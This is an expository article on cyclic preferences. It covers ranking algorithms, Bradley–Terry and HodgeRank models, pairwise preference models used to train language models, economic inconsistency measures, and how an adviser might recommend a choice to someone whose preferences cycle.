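These results are about the worst case. For 20 options, a computer can find the best order by solving the problem for each of about a million subsets, from small to large. For longer lists, a modeller can accept an order that is nearly as good as the best. *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (2010) describes a way to find such an order by asking close to the fewest questions possible, even if the answers cycle.

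Modellers need this extra computation only if they insist on a ranking. Those who accept the cycles can compute a maximal lottery instead, which takes only a linear program that a computer can solve quickly for hundreds of options.

### What it costs to assume transitivity wrongly

Most modellers avoid the hard problem by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which is quick, but its predictions are less accurate if preferences cycle. Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and C over A 60% of the time each, and a researcher compares each pair equally often. The best-fitting scores make each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Every option wins 60% of its comparisons with one rival and 40% with the other, so it wins half in total. Equal scores predict this total, so the best fit gives each option a 50% chance of winning any comparison.

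A model with the right probabilities would predict 60% of choices correctly, while the Bradley–Terry model does no better than a coin toss. (A modeller who broke the tie by guessing the order ABC would be right 60% of the time on two pairs and 40% on the third, or 53.3% overall.)

The log score measures how much probability a model assigned to what happened. The average loss per choice is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or 0.673, with the right probabilities, and ln 2, or 0.693, with the Bradley–Terry model. The difference of 0.020 per choice is small enough that a modeller who looks only at this score could easily overlook the cycle. Over 100 choices, however, the difference adds up, and the right model typically assigns the data about 7.5 times as much probability as the Bradley–Terry model does.

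The table repeats the calculation for weaker and stronger cycles. The last column gives the number of comparisons needed for an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that one pair's share differs from half.

| Share choosing each option over the next | Accuracy lost, in percentage points | Log score lost per choice | Comparisons per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5 | 0.005 | 783 |
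| 60% | 10 | 0.020 | 194 |
| 66.7% | 16.7 | 0.057 | 68 |
| 80% | 30 | 0.193 | about 20 |

If the data come from a group whose members all have total orders, the loss can't be larger than in the 66.7% row, because the three majorities can't all exceed two thirds.

Even 194 comparisons per pair may not be enough to establish the 60% cycle. Each of the three tests has an 80% chance of succeeding, so the chance that all three succeed is only 0.8³, or about 51%. Testing whether the Bradley–Terry model fits would take only about 65 comparisons per pair, but a poor fit doesn't prove that there is a cycle. With 100 options, 194 comparisons per pair would total about 960,000. A modeller with less data may therefore be unable to tell whether assuming transitivity harms her model.

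The model's predictions can be worse if the researcher compares some pairs more often than others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry training finds the scores that minimize log loss, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Suppose the researcher never compares A with C. The model then fits the other two pairs perfectly, with odds of 1.5 to 1 for A over B and for B over C. It multiplies these odds and predicts that people will choose A over C 69% of the time, but they do so only 40% of the time. Its average log loss on that pair is 0.854, which is worse than if it had predicted 50%. The researcher can't detect the cycle from her data, because only a comparison of A with C could reveal it.

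### Separating the ranking from the cycle

A modeller has alternatives to giving each option one score or each pair its own number. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) presents HodgeRank, a method that splits a set of comparisons into a part that fits a ranking and a part that doesn't.

The person from the last section had strengths of preference of 1, 2 and 3 around a cycle. Strengths based on scores would add up to zero, but hers add up to 6, so HodgeRank assigns a cyclic part of 2 to each link and fits the rest with scores.

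| Comparison | Strength | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| B over C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C over A | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The ranking part corresponds to scores of 1/3 for B and C and −2/3 for A. The differences between these scores fit the actual strengths with the smallest sum of squared errors. When every pair has been compared, an option's score is the sum of its strengths against the others, divided by the number of options, much like a Borda score.

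The squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the strengths (2 + 12 = 14), so 12/14 of the variation, or 86%, is cyclic. A ranking would therefore be a poor summary of this person's preferences. In another dataset the cyclic part might be 2%, and a modeller could reasonably ignore it. Some of the cyclic part will be noise, though, so a value above zero isn't evidence of a true cycle.

If some pairs are missing, there may also be a third part, called the harmonic part. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, and nobody has compared A with C or B with D. The answers conflict, but the conflict doesn't show up in any set of three options, because each set is missing a comparison.

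HodgeRank is much easier to compute than the nearest order because it minimizes squared errors, which only requires solving linear equations. But it doesn't reduce the amount of data needed to predict every pair. For 100 options, the ranking part has 99 free parameters, and the remaining cyclic part has 4,851.

To reduce that number, a modeller can assume that the cycles have a simple structure. For example, she can give each option two numbers, so that x = (x₁, x₂), and let the strength of preference for x over y be

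v(x,y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

Giving each option two numbers takes 200 numbers for 100 options, instead of the 4,950 needed to store a separate preference strength for every pair of options. If we treat the two numbers as coordinates and place the options on a circle around the origin, each option beats those in the half-circle ahead of it, so three evenly spaced options form a cycle. Adding more pairs of numbers per option lets the model represent more complicated patterns, and with enough pairs it can represent any set of preference strengths.

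With only two numbers per option, however, no option can beat every member of a cycle. It would need all of them to lie in the half-circle ahead of it, but options within one half-circle can't form a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that with more numbers per option, an option can beat every member of some cycles, but that for any fixed number there are cycles where this is impossible. The paper's solution, which resembles HodgeRank, adds an ordinary score to the cyclic part, so an option with a high enough score can beat everything in the cycle.

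### An application: training language models

Developers of language models have tested these alternatives on a large scale. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers to the same question. A second model, the reward model, uses the Bradley–Terry formula to learn one score for each answer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

A general pairwise model instead reads two answers together and predicts which one people would prefer. It can represent cycles, but it has to run once for every pair. To compare 100 answers, a reward model runs 100 times and a pairwise model runs 4,950 times. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a pairwise model's prediction can also depend on which answer comes first, so checking both orders would double the number of runs. The paper's general preference model avoids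 this by giving each answer a short list of numbers, as in the circle example, so it needs only 100 runs.

The developers also need a way to train on preferences that have no single best answer. Munos and colleagues (2023) proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game in which two players each try to produce the answer people prefer. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that this game's solution is a maximal lottery.

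They tested the difference with a small language model that had to name a favourite colour. The training data were 2,048 simulated comparisons by three people whose rankings had the same structure as those of Condorcet's voters. After standard training, the model almost always named one arbitrary colour. After training with a method related to Nash learning, it named each colour about a third of the time.

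A second test showed that giving each answer a single score can produce a questionable result even without a cycle. Two simulated people ranked red first, green second and blue third, and three ranked blue first, red second and green third. Blue beat each of the other colours by three votes to two, but red won more individual comparisons, seven to blue's six. The model with standard training chose red, while the pairwise method chose blue. Some of the advantage of pairwise methods may therefore come from following majorities rather than from representing cycles.

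The gains on more realistic tasks are mixed. Zhang and colleagues built four sets of comparisons in which preferences cycled by design. For example, the more honest answer was preferred in one pair, the more truthful in the next and the more helpful in the third. Their model predicted 100% of these preferences correctly, while the Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. The Bradley–Terry result is about what one should expect, since a ranking can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle.

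On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, their model scored 82.3% against the baseline's 74.9% when built on a language model with 2 billion parameters, and 91.9% against 90.6% with 8 billion. But the test consists of choosing the better of two answers to a question, usually with only one pair per question. Isolated pairs can't form a cycle, so the improvement must come from something other than the ability to represent cycles, such as the model's greater flexibility.

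Zhang and colleagues also trained language models with both kinds of preference model and compared the results in 12 settings. In all 12, the language models trained with the team's preference model beat a reference model more often than those trained with Bradley–Terry scores. But they also wrote longer answers, which a judge may prefer even when they are no better. After a correction for length, they did worse than the models trained with Bradley–Terry scores in 10 of the 12 settings.

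The combined model of Huang and colleagues needs a few extra numbers per answer. With the 2-billion-parameter model, it improved accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench by 1.23 percentage points, and it did especially well on questions with several equally good answers. A language model trained with it won 44.75% of its comparisons after correction for length, more than models trained with either of the older preference models. However, Huang and colleagues also changed the training procedure by introducing the cyclic part gradually, so the combined preference model may not explain the whole improvement.

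None of these experiments shows that individual people have cyclic preferences about answers. The colour cycle came from pooling the total orders of three simulated people, and the other cycles came from researchers who deliberately switched criteria between pairs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) likewise attributes cycles in this field to averaging different people's preferences. If pooling is the main cause, developers could instead record who made each comparison and give each person, or each group of similar people, a separate set of transitive scores. That model would need more data about each person, but it could show who disagrees with whom, which pooled pairwise preferences cannot.

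## What can be recommended to someone whose stated preferences cycle?

Whichever of the three jobs an adviser recommends to Mr S., he can say he prefers one of the others. She therefore needs a further rule for deciding what is best for him.

Economists have proposed several, and they can lead to different advice. Take a colleague of his, Ms T., who has four offers:

| Post | Salary |
|---|---|
| Full professor | $5,000 |
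| Associate professor | $5,500 |
| Assistant professor | $6,000 |
| Lecturer | $6,500 |

When she compares two posts, she takes the higher rank if it costs her $500 or $1,000, but not if it costs $1,500. She therefore picks the higher rank in five of the six pairs. In the sixth, she would rather be a lecturer than a full professor, and that answer creates three cycles.

### Measuring the inconsistency

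An adviser might first measure how inconsistent the answers are and ignore the inconsistency if it is small. Two of the best-known measures use prices. The shopper described earlier spent $30 in each of three weeks, and each time she could have bought the next bundle in her cycle for $26.

- Afriat's efficiency index is the largest share of her spending that we can count as her budget without finding a violation of GARP. If we count only 26/30 of what she spent, she could no longer have bought the next bundle with money to spare, and the cycle disappears. Her index is about 0.87, where 1 means full consistency.
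- The money pump index, which Echenique and colleagues introduced, is the share of her spending that a trader could extract. The trader sells her each week's bundle for $30 and buys the next one at that week's prices for $26. He makes $4 a week, or $12 in all, which is 13.3% of the $90 she spent.

The two measures agree here because all three gaps are $4, but they can also give opposite results. With one choice of numbers in an example by Echenique and colleagues, a shopper spends 10 cents, 10 cents and $1. The next bundle in the cycle would have cost the same the first two times, but only 1 cent the third time. The money pump index is 99/120, or 82.5%. Afriat's index is 1, because the slightest cut in the first two budgets breaks the cycle, and the third gap doesn't affect the index.

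Echenique and colleagues applied their index to two years of food purchases by 494 households. Of these, 396 violated GARP at least once, but the violations typically amounted to only about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month. The researchers could not rule out errors in the recorded prices as the cause. But their test is biased towards that conclusion, so the result is weak evidence that the households were consistent.

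Neither index shows which preference the adviser should disregard. *Cardinal Revealed Preference, Price-Dependent Utility, and Consistent Binary Choice* (Aguiar and Serrano, 2018) uses the same dollar gaps to rank the bundles. If a shopper gave up a saving of $2 to buy one bundle instead of another, and on another occasion gave up only $1 to do the opposite, the first bundle ranks higher. This settles direct contradictions but not the three-week cycle, in which each bundle leads the next by $4 and the leads themselves form a cycle.

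A measure by Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester needs no prices and produces a ranking. For each possible ranking, the adviser counts the swaps, which are the available options ranked above the chosen one in each choice. She then recommends the top option in the ranking with the fewest swaps. When the choices are between pairs, this ranking is the nearest order, which can be hard to compute for a long list but is easy for four posts. If Ms T. reverses her preference for the lectureship over the full professorship, her answers fit the order of academic rank exactly. No other single reversal would make her answers fit a ranking, so the adviser recommends the full professorship. For Mr S., three rankings tie with one swap each, and each puts a different job first.

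This approach assumes that the cycle is a mistake and that the outvoted answer is the mistaken one, which can be wrong. Ms T. may have neglected the $500 because it seemed small next to her salary, as Tversky's car buyer neglected the price of each extra. In that case, her preference for the lectureship is the only answer in which she took the money seriously, and the adviser discards it. If the cycle isn't a mistake, the adviser overrules a preference that Ms T. really holds. A low score doesn't justify overruling it, because a sincere cycle can also involve small sums.

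### Keeping only what no other choice contradicts

A more cautious adviser never overrules a choice. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, so choices from larger menus matter as well as choices from pairs.

Bernheim and Rangel show that under weak assumptions this relation has no cycles. To see why, suppose it ranked A above B, B above C and C above A. A person offered all three would have to pick one, but the option ranked above her pick would also be available, so her choice would contradict one of the three rankings.

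The argument works only if she chooses from the whole menu. If the adviser has only Mr S.'s three answers about pairs, no choice contradicts any of them, and the rule returns the same cycle. Nishimura makes this point about pairwise data in general.

Suppose Ms T. also chooses from every larger menu. Whenever both the full professorship and the lectureship are on offer, she rejects the full professorship because of the salary gap and takes the highest remaining rank. She therefore chooses the associate professorship when offered all four posts.

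- She never picks the assistant professorship or the lectureship when she could be an associate professor, so the associate professorship ranks above both.
- She never picks the lectureship when she could be an assistant professor, so the assistant professorship ranks above it.
- She never picks the full professorship when she could be a lecturer, so the lectureship ranks above it.
- She sometimes picks the full professorship over the associate one and sometimes does the reverse, so neither ranks above the other.

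Only the associate professorship has nothing above it, so the adviser recommends that.

The count of swaps would also change if the adviser included all 11 menus of two or more posts. Three rankings would then tie at four swaps each, and two of them put the associate professorship first. Her advice can therefore depend on which questions she asked.

Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't require the adviser to call the cycle a mistake. *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, a later paper by Bernheim, presents this as the approach's main advantage, because it respects choices without unverifiable assumptions about what people are trying to achieve. The rule does little harm if Ms T.'s cycle is sincere. But if she passed over the full professorship for the lectureship only because $1,500 looked large on the page, the adviser's recommendation is based on a mistake. The rule can also leave many options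 unranked when a person's choices vary a lot.

### The transitive core

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, assumes that the person has a true ranking and that her mistakes distort it. He keeps a preference only if no third option conflicts with it. Formally, x ranks at least as high as y in the transitive core if and only if, for every option z:

- if z ≽ x, then z ≽ y
- if y ≽ z, then x ≽ z

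When someone's stated preferences cycle, x can be ranked at least as high as y if every option they consider at least as good as x is also at least as good as y, and x is at least as good as every option that y is at least as good as. This ranking is always transitive, though it may leave some pairs unranked.

The rule works best for differences too small to notice. For the coffee drinker with a threshold of half a cube of sugar, the core uses the same kind of indirect comparison that separated her cups earlier. Cup 80 is as good to her as cup 40 but not as good as cup 0, so cup 40 can't rank as high as cup 0. Cup 0 passes both tests against cup 40, so it ranks higher. Repeating this for every pair puts all 401 cups in order of sweetness.

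Nishimura proves that the core recovers the full order in this way if the options span more than twice the threshold. With only cups 0 to 60, she would be indifferent between cup 20 and every other cup, and the same would be true of cup 30. Comparing each with a third cup would not distinguish them, so the core would treat them as equally good.

For Mr S., the core does not rank any of the three professorships above another. The full professorship fails to rank above the associate one because the first condition fails when z is the assistant professorship, which he finds better than the full professorship but not as good as the associate one. The other two comparisons fail in the same way.

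No rule can rank any two options in a strict cycle of three if it never contradicts an answer, produces a transitive result and ignores the options' names. If it kept A over B, it would also have to keep B over C, because the cycle looks the same from every position. Transitivity would then put A above C, but the person said she prefers C to A. An adviser who wants to say more needs other information, such as prices, a choice from the full menu or a further conversation.

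Ms T.'s core contains only one ranking, the associate professorship above the assistant professorship, because her preference for the lectureship over the full professorship conflicts with every comparison that involves either post. The adviser can therefore tell her only not to become an assistant professor. With more options, the core retains more. Regenwetter and colleagues' imaginary chooser prefers the higher of any two numbers from 0 to 101, except that she prefers 0 over 101. The core ranks the numbers from 1 to 100 correctly but leaves out 0 and 101, whereas reversing that one preference would restore the whole order.

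When regret makes preferences cycle, the core still ranks one gamble above another if it pays more in every state. An adviser who needs a complete ranking could score each option by the number of options it is at least as good as. Nishimura shows that these scores never contradict the core, but they also rank options that the core leaves unranked. Ms T.'s full and associate professorships tie for the highest score.

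If the cycle is not a mistake, relying on the core means discarding real preferences. Suppose the university withdraws two of its offers, leaving Ms T. to choose between the full and associate professorships. She has said clearly which she prefers, and her reason may have nothing to do with lectureships, but an adviser who relies on the core would still have no advice for her. The core is useful for finding which preferences are beyond dispute when answers may contain errors, but it is a poor guide for someone whose preferences really depend on which options are being compared.

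### Asking again

All these rules use answers that the client has already given. The adviser could instead show Ms T. the conflict and ask whether she wants to change any of her answers. This treats the cycle as a possible mistake and leaves her to decide. Whether it works depends on how people react to seeing the conflict.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, studied this with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They showed them several rules for choosing between lotteries, using coloured circles to represent the lotteries. Under the transitivity rule, someone who picks A over B and B over C automatically gets A when the choice is between A and C. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves, and the decision could affect their pay. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule,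 to see whether people would accept any rule an experimenter offered. Under the opposite of transitivity, the same person gets C.

Of the participants, 83% adopted transitivity as a rule for their choices and 11% adopted its opposite. Everyone then made 33 choices among lotteries that the researchers had picked to provoke violations. Of those who had adopted transitivity, 43% broke it. Participants who had broken either rule after adopting it then saw the rule next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

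| Response to the conflict | Transitivity (41 conflicts) | Its opposite (22 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed choices to fit the rule | 66% | 0% |
| Dropped the rule and kept the choices | 5% | 50% |
| Left the conflict | 17% | 23% |
| Made other changes | 12% | 27% |

The contrast between the columns is good evidence that people weren't just obeying whatever rule was on the screen. Most people who want to be transitive seem to regard their own violations as mistakes. But there were only 41 conflicts, and the experiment provides no evidence about people who cycled and had never adopted the rule, because Nielsen and Rehbeck did not ask them to reconsider.

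Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, did ask them, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They left out the opposite rules, which might have made the sensible ones look better than they would alone. They also showed which payoffs occurred together, so that participants could see reasons to break a rule. One of their triples has three states, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%:

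- X pays €24, €5 or €5.
- Y pays €14, €14 or €3.
- Z pays €9 whatever happens.

Someone whose preferences cycle can have a reason for each choice. If she hates to miss out, she might choose Y over X to avoid getting €5 when she could have had €14, Z over Y to avoid getting €3 instead of €9, and X over Z to avoid getting €9 instead of €24.

Of 237 students in Bonn, 68% adopted the transitivity rule and 28% broke it at least once. All of them then reviewed their choices. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if, after the review, the student accepted the rule and her choices fitted it. They called it intentional if she did not accept the rule and her choices still broke it. Of the clear-cut violations, 73% were intentional. Among 112 other students, who saw the lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format, the figure was 83%.

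Much of the disagreement comes from which students the researchers counted. Among students who had adopted transitivity at the start, Herweg and colleagues found that fewer than half of the clear-cut violations were intentional. Their higher figure, which includes students who declined the rule, probably overstates how many people reject transitivity after thinking about it. A student may have declined the rule only because she wanted to make her own choices, and if she then left those choices as they were, perhaps because she was tired, her violation counted as intentional. Across the four rules in the study, students had changed their minds about the rule in only 29% of the intentional violations. Still, the experiment shows that an adviser can't assume that every client whose preferences cycle wants help removing the cycle.

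A revised answer isn't necessarily a better one. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked Cornell students to choose between imaginary retirement investments, then showed them their own cycles and let them either rank the options or tick a box to say they didn't want to. The 237 students who attended two sessions ranked the options in 73% of 591 cases. They had 38.1% of the possible cycles at the start and 5.3% by the end of the second session.

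Part of this drop follows from the method. A ranking can't contain a cycle, so a student who wanted to keep hers had to refuse to rank, just as Bob couldn't fill in a ranked ballot honestly. However, few of the students who refused seem to have been defending their cycles. The most common reason, given in 46% of refusals, was that the student didn't know which option she preferred. In another 15%, the student said the options were equally good.

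The average number of cycles per student fell from 1.1 to 0.1 in the first session, but was back at 0.8 when the students returned for the second session two to four weeks later. If the revisions had uncovered settled preferences, the final answers in the two sessions should also have agreed much better than the initial ones. Among students who saw the same amounts of money both times, agreement was only slightly higher for the final answers (77.7%) than for the initial ones (72.5%).

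If the cycle is not a mistake, asking again does the least harm of the four approaches, as long as the client can keep her answers. She may still give up a considered preference because she thinks the adviser expects her to. Benjamin and colleagues tried to limit this pressure by also asking students to reconsider pairs of choices that were already consistent, and the students almost never changed those.

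### Four pieces of advice for Ms T.

| Rule | Recommendation | Is the cycle a mistake? | Risk if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest swaps, using pairs | Full professor | Yes, in the outvoted answer | Overrules a real preference |
| Bernheim and Rangel, using all menus | Associate professor | Not necessarily | Little, but the rule can preserve slips |
| Transitive core | Anything but assistant professor | Yes, but often without saying where | Withholds advice she could use |
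| Asking again | Whatever she decides | She says | She may feel pressed to change |

Asking Ms T. again could even lead to the lectureship, which neither of the first two rules would recommend. If she decides on reflection that she had underrated the money, she might reverse her preference between the associate and assistant professorships and also come to prefer the lectureship to both. That would change two of her answers instead of one, but her new ranking would be as consistent as the order of rank.

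An adviser who can talk to her client should first ask again, without insisting on a ranking. If Ms T.'s preferences still cycle and she has to accept one of the four posts, her choice from all four is her most relevant answer, because that is the decision she faces. An adviser who sets a default for thousands of savers can't talk to each of them, but she could use the transitive core to rule out the clearly worse options and let the savers choose among the rest.
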